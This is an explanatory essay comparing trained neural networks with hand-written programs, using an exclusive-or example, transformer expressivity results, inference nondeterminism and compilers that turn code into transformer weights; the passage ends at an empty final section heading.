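# Are trained neural networks and hand-written programs the same kind of object?

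## Two ways of making a program

In the broadest sense, a program is anything a computer follows to turn inputs into outputs. For most of the history of computing, programmers worked out the steps themselves and wrote them as explicit logic in a language such as C++ or Python. Since the 2010s another method has become common. Engineers lay out a neural network, an arrangement of many small arithmetic units. They then run a procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots now depend largely on networks made this way.

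It is not obvious whether a trained neural network and a hand-written program are the same kind of object. Both run as instructions on the same machines, and a user who sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to tell which one they are using. The difference is clear from their files, though. A hand-written program consists of conditions, loops and names that have a purpose in the design, whereas a trained network consists mostly of numbers, sometimes billions of them, that nobody chose individually.

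"Hand-written" describes a program's form, so explicit logic in a programming language counts as hand-written even when an AI coding tool produced it, as is now common.

### Exclusive-or on two bits

A very small task is enough to put the two side by side. Exclusive-or takes two bits, x and y, each of them 0 or 1, and gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The hand-written version is a single comparison, which in Python reads `int(x != y)`. A network for the same task has two intermediate units, known as hidden units, and one output:

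- h1 = ReLU(x + y)
- h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(z, 0). It leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. With only four possible inputs, a reader can check the network completely:

| x | y | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
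| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h1 counts the ones, h2 is nonzero only when both bits are 1, and the output subtracts two from that count when they are. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) present this network in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, and take it from the 2016 deep learning textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Jurafsky and Martin's version passes the output through one more ReLU, which changes nothing because all four results are already 0 or 1.

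The network needs hidden units because a single unit of the simplest sort cannot compute exclusive-or, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x + w₂y + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The input (0,0) must give 0, so b is at most zero. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b both exceed zero, and so does their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is at most zero, subtracting one b cannot make that sum smaller. So w₁ + w₂ + b also exceeds zero, and the unit outputs 1 for (1,1), where exclusive-or requires 0. The hidden layer solves this by giving (0,1) and (1,0) the same values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, after which one weighted sum is enough.

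The comparison and the network agree only when both inputs are bits. For x = y = 0.5, the comparison returns 0 because the inputs are equal, while the network returns 1. Neither result is wrong, because the task doesn't specify an output for such inputs.

This network is an imperfect example of a trained one because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, they stipulated its weights, whereas in real applications an algorithm learns them. A network doesn't have to be trained, since a person with enough patience can set its weights by hand.

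### Weights, architecture and training

The exclusive-or network contains nine adjustable numbers. Four of them, all equal to 1, set how strongly the two inputs affect the two hidden units. Two more, 1 and −2, set how strongly the hidden units affect the output. The remaining three are biases, constants that the units add to their sums: 0 for h1, −1 for h2 and 0 for the output. Engineers usually call all such numbers weights, including the biases.

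People choose the architecture, which is the fixed arrangement into which the weights go. Here it has two inputs, two hidden units with ReLU, and one output. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a network with many layers, each layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the biases, and applies a fixed function such as ReLU.

Gradient descent finds weights by repeatedly changing each one a little in the direction that reduces a measured error. Suppose that the weight on h2, called v here, started at −1 instead of −2, with the other eight numbers already right. The network would then output 1 for the input (1,1), where the correct answer is 0. On this input the output is 2 + v, so the squared error is (2 + v)², and its slope at v = −1 is 2. A positive slope means that the error grows as v grows, so v should go down. If each step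 moves v by a tenth of the slope, the first step takes v to −1.2, the output drops to 0.8, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.64. Every further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so v is about −1.99 after twenty steps and keeps getting closer to −2 without reaching it. Real training adjusts all the weights together and uses a method called backpropagation to calculate every slope efficiently.

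A specification is a statement, separate from the program, of what the program should do. For exclusive-or, it could be that the output is 1 exactly when the two input bits differ. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so a list of four examples also specifies it completely. No collection of labelled photographs can do this for a program that recognises cats, because it would contain only a tiny sample of all possible photographs.

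People who disagree about whether a neural network is "just code" are sometimes talking about different things: the code that trains the network, the code that runs it, or the trained weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition for software, had to separate these when it wrote a similar definition for AI. The AI definition calls for developers to release the source code for training and running a system, and lists the parameters separately, with their own terms. It describes weights as learned parameters that "overlay the model architecture to produce an output from a given input".

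In the exclusive-or case, the training code is a loop that tries the four examples, measures the error and nudges the nine numbers. It is not needed once training ends. The running code multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and it does the same for any weights that fit the architecture. Changing the output weights from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1 makes the network compute "or", which gives 1 when at least one bit is 1. Changing them to 0 and 1 makes it compute "and". The running code is identical in all three cases, so someone who read only that code could not tell which function the network computes.

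### Functions, algorithms and implementations

Computer scientists use three terms to describe how two programs can be the same in one respect and different in another. A function is just the pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing a function. An implementation is a particular program that carries out an algorithm.

Sorting is the usual example. The function takes a list, say 3, 1, 4, 2, and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms for computing it. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the sorted halves. Quicksort picks one element, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each group the same way. One algorithm can also be implemented by many different programs. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) describes a teacher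 who explains mergesort to a class and sends the students home to program it. The students would come back with many different programs, all implementing mergesort.

Yanofsky makes this picture into a definition, in which an algorithm is the set of all programs that are "essentially" the same. Swapping the order of two unrelated steps does not produce a new algorithm, and neither does running a loop one time fewer and writing out the last round separately. It is hard to decide which differences to ignore. Ignoring none makes every program its own algorithm, while grouping all programs that compute the same function makes mergesort and quicksort the same algorithm. Yanofsky chooses a rule between these extremes and concedes that the choice is subjective and that different purposes call for different rules. Others doubt the whole approach, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) had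 already raised objections to treating algorithms as classes of equivalent programs.

Even without a sharp boundary the vocabulary is useful. On two bits, the comparison `x != y` and the exclusive-or network compute the same function. Most people would say that they use different algorithms, since one tests whether the inputs match and the other does arithmetic on their sum. Yet a programmer could write that arithmetic in Python as well:

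`max(x + y, 0) - 2 * max(x + y - 1, 0)`

This line is hand-written code, and it follows the network's method step for step. More than one network uses this method, since doubling the weights going into h1 and halving the weight coming out of it leaves all the outputs unchanged. So any deep difference between hand-written programs and trained networks does not lie in which functions they compute or, in this small case, in the algorithm. It is much harder to say how far this holds for networks with billions of weights, because nobody knows what algorithm most of them use.

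### "Software 2.0" and the idea that weights are code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also led AI work at the carmaker Tesla, did much to popularize the claim that weights are a form of code. His 2017 essay *Software 2.0* argued that neural networks are a new way of making software, not just another tool for classifying data. In Software 1.0, his term for conventional programming, a programmer writes each line and so picks out one point in the space of all possible programs. In Software 2.0, people state a goal, such as fitting a set of examples, and write an architecture, a rough skeleton that marks off a region of program space. Gradient descent then searches that region for a program that works. The resulting program is written in weights, a language people do not write in; Karpathy reported that he had tried and found it "kind of hard".

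The essay's second analogy is hard to reconcile with the slogan. Programmers ordinarily compile their source code, translating it mechanically into a binary file that the machine can run. For Software 2.0, Karpathy compared the dataset and the architecture to source code, training to compiling, and the finished network to the binary. On that reading, the weights are code only in the sense that a binary is code, and the people who collect and clean the data are the new programmers.

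Karpathy expected neural networks to take over a growing share of the work that explicit code had done, and in some places they did. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025, he recalled that as the neural network in Tesla's driving software grew, engineers deleted the C++ code it replaced. Marton Trencseni responded to the talk in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (2025), observing that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run on deterministic code. In Trencseni's view, the change was that AI tools now helped write that code.

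The terms have shifted since 2017. In the 2025 talk Karpathy still identified Software 2.0 with the weights, but he added a Software 3.0, in which people program a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text, by giving it instructions in English. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-drafted account of an interview, which Karpathy read through before posting, still describes the Software 2.0 program as "learned into weights". In Software 3.0, however, the program is the text given to the trained model, and the model acts as an interpreter, which carries out a program written by someone else. According to the same account, Karpathy began to trust AI agents with large pieces of explicit code in December 2025. People now use trained networks to write a great deal of Software 1.0, which is not quite the replacement that the 2017 essay described.

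The Open Source Initiative, in the answers that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, calls it a misunderstanding to equate training data with source code and denies that people program AI systems in the conventional sense. It contrasts these systems with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans programmed the kernel, developers can read and change its source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from it. Large language models acquire their abilities during training, often in ways that nobody can predict or explain, and even their makers struggle to repeat a training run exactly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar distinction in April 2025. He wrote that a character in a video game speaks a line of dialogue because a person programmed it to, while generative AI systems are "grown" more than built, a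 phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Karpathy would agree that no one writes the weights, and the Open Source Initiative would agree that a computer runs them; it counts them among the things a developer needs to modify a system. The two sides disagree about which of the things people do with a program should determine what kind of object it is. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, sorts those activities into four operations that can be compared one at a time: running a program, making it, understanding why it gives its outputs, and verifying that it meets its specification.

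## What happens when each is run

Petricek says in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* that someone who looked only at execution would hardly see a difference between the two kinds of program. This is nearly right at the level of the processor, and the exclusive-or example is small enough to check it.

### Exclusive-or on a processor

A processor carries out simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another place in the program. If a programmer writes the comparison in a language such as C, a compiler might produce these steps:

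1. Load x and y.
2. Compare them.
3. If they are equal, jump to step 6.
4. Set the result to 1.
5. Jump to step 7.
6. Set the result to 0.
7. Return the result.

The steps the processor runs depend on the input. For x = y = 1 it runs steps 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and for x = 1 and y = 0 it runs steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7.

The network performs six multiplications, six additions and two maximums, in the same order for all four inputs. For x = y = 1, the processor computes h1 as 1·1 + 1·1 + 0 = 2 and keeps the larger of 2 and 0, which is 2. It computes h2 as 1·1 + 1·1 − 1 = 1 and keeps the larger of 1 and 0, which is 1. The output is then 1·2 + (−2)·1 + 0 = 0. The ReLU can choose between two values without a jump, because common processors have an instruction that returns the larger of two numbers.

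Both versions therefore end up as ordinary machine instructions. Large networks mostly run on GPUs, chips that do a great deal of arithmetic at once. The instructions there still belong to conventional programs, but each can do more arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes an example of a single instruction that multiplies a 64-by-16 block of numbers by a 16-by-128 block, which takes 131,072 multiplications.

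### Are the weights instructions or data?

When a trained network runs, the processor executes instructions such as "multiply", and the weights are among the numbers it multiplies. If the program is what the processor executes, then the weights are data, and the program is the short routine that runs any network of the same architecture.

But the same test also classifies the Python comparison `int(x != y)` as data. Python normally translates this line into bytecode, a compact list of codes for steps such as "load x" and "compare", rather than into processor instructions. An interpreter, a separate program usually written in C, then reads the codes one by one and performs the matching operations. The processor executes the interpreter and only reads the bytecode, yet everyone still counts Python programs as programs.

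This is possible because instructions are stored as bits in the same memory as data. John von Neumann set out this stored-program idea in a 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC, an early computer. Alan Turing had used the principle in 1936 in a theoretical universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it. A pattern of bits is an instruction only because a machine treats it as one. For example, a compiler treats a program as data, and the processor then executes that program.

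Unlike weights, a bytecode determines which operation comes next, and it can send the interpreter back to an earlier step. A weight in the exclusive-or network only sets how much one multiplication contributes to a sum, while the architecture fixes the order of operations. Even when a weight is zero, which in effect cuts the connection, the processor still does the multiplication. In this respect, weights are more like the settings of a very flexible formula than a list of steps.

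But the settings determine which function the network computes, as the change from exclusive-or to "and" showed. An engineer could also write the nine numbers into the code as constants, which would remove the need for a separate file of weights without changing the outputs. So weights are data to the processor, but they serve most of the purpose of a program's text for someone who wants to know why this network computes exclusive-or. The issue has reached the UK Supreme Court, in a patent dispute that depended partly on what counts as a program. Researchers have also built interpreters out of transformer weights, where the weights act as the fixed program and the input contains the instructions.

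### Fixed work and open-ended loops

The clearest difference when they run is how the amount of work depends on the input. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both a and b. It replaces the pair with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 1000 and 10 it needs one division. For 987 and 610, which have the same total number of digits, it needs fourteen. Some loops never stop, and Turing proved that there is no general method for telling in advance which ones will stop.

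A forward pass always stops. In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position first takes a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention. Then a small network, similar in form to the exclusive-or network, processes each position separately. A longer text requires more arithmetic in every layer but no more layers, so an easy question and a hard one take the same amount of computation if they have the same number of tokens. Some models branch by sending each token to a few of many sub-networks, but this does not add steps.

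### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists describe the limits of such a computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. One circuit handles inputs of one length only, so they consider a family of circuits, with one for each input length n. The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve under these conditions:

- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
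- A gate may have any number of inputs.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The depth, meaning the longest path from input to output, stays below the same constant for every n.

Parity, which extends exclusive-or to n bits, outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd, and it belongs to TC0. One layer of gates can test in parallel whether the input contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and a few more layers can then check whether the count is odd. Without MAJORITY gates, the class shrinks to AC0, which does not contain parity.

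*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proven results on what transformers can compute. One result covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and softmax attention, the smooth weighting that real models use. If such a transformer stores each number with about log n bits, where n is the input length, then in one forward pass it can answer only yes-or-no questions that are in TC0. With a constant number of bits, it can answer only those in AC0. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit, which needs MAJORITY gates to average over n positions. Because the number of layers is fixed, stacking these circuits still gives constant depth. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits grows as a power of n.

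Chiang's example of a task beyond this limit is evaluating a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), where ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean and, or and not. A transformer can check in one pass that the brackets match. But evaluating formulas of any length is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class whose circuit depth may grow logarithmically with the size of the input. A few lines of hand-written code can do it. The task is beyond the limit only if TC0 is smaller than NC1, which nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

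TC0 is also only an upper limit. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) records a conjecture that softmax transformers cannot solve some problems in the class. Transformers match TC0 exactly if the input comes with enough blank padding tokens to work in, according to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026). All these theorems are about inputs that grow without limit. For inputs up to a fixed length, a large enough network can store every answer.

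Experiments suggest the limit matters at modest lengths too. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, gave small transformers a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60, and asked for their combined effect. A hand-written loop would update a running result after each item. Transformers trained to write out that running result were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. When the researchers erased the written steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models trained without written steps succeeded only on short sequences, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed. The theory predicts the fall to chance, again on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

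### Turing completeness through generated tokens

Language models get around the limit by writing out those steps. A model produces one token, the surrounding software appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This is a loop, with the text as its memory. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, may repeat the loop thousands of times. These models depend on the chain. In tests by He and colleagues, erasing it lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

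A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Python is Turing complete if it has unlimited memory.

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating one token for each step, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. On the next pass, attention finds the symbol most recently written at the current tape position, and the small network in the layer applies the matching rule. Early proofs relied on hard attention, which ignores every position except the highest-scoring ones. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues gave the first proof for softmax attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025). Their transformer imitates a machine that works by counting, because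 softmax attention counts well but has trouble pinpointing a position on a tape.

Some resource always has to grow with the computation, and the proofs differ in which one. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) fix both the number of weights and their precision, and lengthen only the context window, the stretch of text the model can attend to. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) use softmax and coarse rounding, as real models do, but need a slightly larger network for longer computations. They estimate that a common 16-bit format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

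| Proof | Attention | What must grow | Tokens needed for t steps of a Turing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Precision, in proportion to t, and the context | Exponential in t |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Context window, in proportion to the memory used | Proportional to t times the memory used |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Layers and width, as log t; context, in proportion to t | Proportional to t |

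Turing machines are also a slow way to run ordinary algorithms, because they must move along the tape to reach each item. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that avoids this movement. Each pass of the transformer looks up the current position in a program, fetches the instruction and the numbers it needs, and executes it, much as a processor does. Sorting then takes close to its textbook number of steps.

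Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of this literature does not concern any single model. A theorem that lets the context window or the precision grow with the input covers a family of models, whereas a deployed model has a fixed window and precision. Its computational power then depends on what the surrounding software does when the window fills up. If the software replaces old text with a short summary, the system has only constant memory and cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string is a palindrome. If the software treats the text as a queue, reading from the front and adding new tokens at the back, the system can compute whatever a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input. If the system can read and write external memory, it can be Turing complete. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) likewise reports that finite-precision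 transformers are not Turing complete on inputs of unlimited length, while agents that combine them with a memory module are.

The objection is sound, but it is a weak reason to separate networks from hand-written programs, because a laptop also has finite memory. People who call Python Turing complete imagine a fixed program with as much memory as it needs. Li and Wang's theorem is the closest counterpart for networks, in which the weights are fixed and the context window grows.

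More importantly, these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that periodically summarised their work solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that wrote one unbroken chain failed once the chain became too long. Making these models larger helped, but increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

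### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Much of the unpredictability that people often cite as a difference between language models and ordinary software is deliberate. A forward pass gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hand-written programs use random numbers too, and in either case fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, makes the choices repeatable. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

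The underlying reason is that computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, about 16 in the standard 64-bit format. The order of addition then affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰ and rounding removes it.
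- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Another demonstration in the article adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The total should always be exactly zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as the reason the order of addition changes from one request to the next. A server processes requests from several users together, and its code splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. A popular explanation was that the many cores of a GPU finish at unpredictable times and add their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejected this for language models because a typical forward pass contains no step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication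 1,000 times on a GPU also gave results that were identical down to the last bit.

To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one is selected, and the later tokens are then computed from different text.

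The fix was to rewrite the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new routines slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source system for running language models, soon built on the method.

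The variation came from the hand-written code that ran the network; the lab did not change any weights. The same thing can happen in parallel programs unrelated to machine learning. If 100 cores each add a floating-point number to a shared total as soon as they are ready, the total can differ between runs. Language models are more exposed to this than most software because their computation consists almost entirely of floating-point sums, and when two words are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. A program that compares whole numbers, like the hand-written exclusive-or, does no rounding.

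### Telling them apart from the outside

An engineer who had only a record of the instructions a processor executed could make a good guess, for most programs, at whether the program was a neural network or written by hand. The engineer could not be sure, because the record doesn't show whether a person chose the numbers or gradient descent found them. Long runs of multiplication and addition, in the same order whatever the input, suggest a neural network. But a hand-written image filter leaves a similar record, and so does the line of Python that copies the exclusive-or network's arithmetic. A language model that writes out its reasoning doesn't fit the pattern either, because it loops for as long as the input seems to require.

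## Compiling hand-written code into network weights

A person can set the nine numbers of the exclusive-or network by hand, but this soon becomes impractical as networks grow, so researchers have written compilers that translate explicit logic into weights. These compilers use no training examples or gradient descent, yet their output, an architecture and a file of numbers, has the same form as a trained network.

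### Counting letters in RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes it as a language for specifying a transformer's weights in a form people can read. Its main operations correspond to parts of a transformer layer:

- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately. The small network in each layer, known as the feed-forward network, does the same.
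- `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. This corresponds to choosing where attention goes.
- `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, as attention does.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a forward pass has none either.

A short RASP program can count how often each letter of a word occurs. For "hello" it should return 1, 1, 2, 2, 1:

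`same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)`

`hist = selector_width(same)`

The first line marks every pair of positions that hold the same letter. The second counts the marks for each position. Attention can only average, though, so RASP builds `selector_width` from the other operations with the help of a start marker, an extra token at the front of the word. Every position selects the marker as well as its own letter. It then averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else:

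| Letter | Positions selected | Average | 1/average − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | marker, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | marker, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | marker, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | marker, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | marker, o | 1/2 | 1 |

One attention head, a unit that computes one such set of averages, can do the first part. Suppose each position carries a list of numbers with one slot per letter, with 1 in the slot for its own letter and 0 in the others. Weights can then give a pair of positions a score of 100 if the letters match and 0 if they don't, and give the marker a score of 100 with every letter. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so a letter that doesn't match gets less than 10⁻⁴³ times the weight of a matching letter, and rounding removes it. The feed-forward network then turns the average into a count. In a five-letter word the average can only be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, and a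 few ReLU units can map these values to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

### Tracr

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a RASP program needs, but they did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind built *Tracr*, a compiler that produces them. They wanted networks whose workings they already knew, so that they could test tools for interpreting them.

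Tracr first builds a graph of the program and lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input. Tracr then turns each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block, using a library of hand-designed parts. It arranges these in layers so that each one comes after those whose results it uses. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every position carries from layer to layer. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

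One of Tracr's examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for a variable that is 1 when the token is "x", and one for the answer. A feed-forward layer computes the variable, and an attention layer averages it over the tokens so far. The compiled network's first and last layers do nothing, because Tracr's architecture always alternates attention and feed-forward layers, starting with attention.

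Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built *ALTA*, a later compiler that supports loops. It compiles programs into transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, and the researchers used it to build networks that compute parity and addition for inputs of any length.

### Interpreters made of weights

Tracr compiles each program into the weights of a new network. The construction by Li and colleagues also puts the program in the weights, with one group of attention heads for each line, and works through it much as a processor does. The alternative is to compile an interpreter into a network once and supply programs to it as data.

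*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that programmers can compile C and C++ to. Each position in the transformer carries only 36 numbers. The program is part of the input. For example, a program that adds 3 and 5 has instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. The network then writes a record of the execution token by token, using at most five tokens per instruction.

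The network cannot overwrite anything it has written, so to read memory it has to find the latest record for an address. Attention can do this with two numbers per record. A record for address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a request for address i has the query (i, 1). Multiplying these pairwise and adding gives a score of 2ij − j². This equals i² − (i − j)², so it is largest when j = i. For example, a request for address 3 scores 8 with address 2, 9 with address 3 and 8 with address 4. The network uses hard attention, so it reads only the highest-scoring record, which is the one for address 3. Since the keys are points in a plane, the software can find that record without scoring all the others, and the time per lookup grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

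The system generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and can run for millions of steps. Tzamos reports that it solved every puzzle in a set of hard Sudoku benchmarks by running a compiled solver, and took less than three minutes on one famously difficult puzzle. The post describes the model at one point as "learning" the interpreter, but Percepta, the company where Tzamos did the work, describes its published code as a way to "Compile programs directly into transformer weights".

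Turkcan's *Loom* (2026) keeps the program in the network's state instead. Loom is an eight-layer transformer that takes a table of numbers, by default 155 rows by 1,024 columns, and returns an updated table of the same size. The table contains the program, its memory and a counter that points to the current instruction. Each forward pass executes one instruction, and the surrounding software feeds the table back in until the program stops. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* set out this design in 2023 with one type of instruction, and Turkcan extended it to 22.

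Loom's first layer finds the current instruction, and the next two fetch the numbers it needs. The fourth layer subtracts, which is enough for all 22 instructions. For example, adding b is the same as subtracting −b, and copying a value is the same as subtracting zero from it. The other layers store the result, choose the next instruction and remove rounding errors. Turkcan checked the subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Loom also passed 111 tests of single instructions and compiled C programs.

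It is very slow. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, because the whole table passes through all eight layers for every instruction. A version of the game Snake needs about 84 steps each time the snake moves, so each move takes more than 0.8 seconds. An ordinary processor could run 84 instructions in well under a microsecond.

In both systems, the weights play the role of Python's interpreter, while the C program is still data.

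### Circuits inside a trained language model

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds exact arithmetic to two language models already trained on text, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. It widens their residual streams and uses the new dimensions for circuits that add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products. Here the arithmetic procedure is in the weights, and the input is just a problem such as "999+1=".

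The main difficulty was that these models rescale the numbers at each position before using them, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold. A rule such as "carry 1 if the sum is above 9.5" fails if the sum has shrunk to a tenth of its size. So Sah's circuits keep a reference value next to each quantity and work with the ratio of the two, which stays the same because rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. When Sah replaced this method with a single fixed scale, accuracy fell to 8.3% on Granite and 20.0% on Qwen.

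Sah compared the circuits with LoRA, a common way to train a model further by adjusting a small set of added weights. The LoRA versions trained on 12,800 arithmetic examples:

| Model | Original | After LoRA training | With compiled circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 24.7% | 42.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 73.7% | 61.7% | 99.7% |

The circuits did not cause all of the remaining errors. In a separate test of 1,200 problems, Granite's circuits got 99.17% right with 16-bit numbers and 100% with 32-bit numbers, but the model sometimes added to or altered the answer afterwards. The circuits stayed inactive on all 11,134 prompts that should not have triggered them, and the models' scores on reasoning benchmarks hardly changed. Memory use rose from 6.83 to 7.89 GiB for Granite and from 7.94 to 10.65 GiB for Qwen.

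The compiled and trained parts did not always work well together. In one version, the circuits compiled into Granite wrote answers one digit at a time, although Granite normally puts up to three digits in a token. Granite's accuracy on 60 mathematical word problems dropped from 68% to 37%. The circuits had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong. The trained part had misread the unfamiliar tokens, for example as decimals. Sah fixed this by making the circuits group digits the way Granite does.

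### Compiling one trained network into another

Trained networks, as well as hand-written code, can be compiled into another network's weights. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, trained a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, then compiled it into Qwen3.5-0.8B, a larger conversational model. The result is a single file in which Qwen answers ordinary questions and passes requests for stories to the small network.

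They designed the small network so that exact compilation would be possible. Qwen stores numbers in a 16-bit format that is exact for whole numbers only up to 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore restricted the inner network to small whole-number weights and to neurons that output 1 if their sum z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, two ReLU units can reproduce such a neuron:

ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

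If θ is 5, a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1. In runs of 300 characters, the compiled network produced exactly the same text as a separate whole-number version.

The combined file is 18.1 GB, whereas 0.8 billion weights at two bytes each need only about 1.6 GB. The restrictions also seem to have hurt the stories, which lose track of their characters within a few sentences. Chawla and Dhiman compare their system with QwenPU, an earlier project that compiles a processor into a Qwen model and runs another small story network on it as a C program. QwenPU's network predicts unseen stories better, at 0.894 bits per character against 1.145 for LM². But QwenPU generates about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story, while LM² generates one.

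### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

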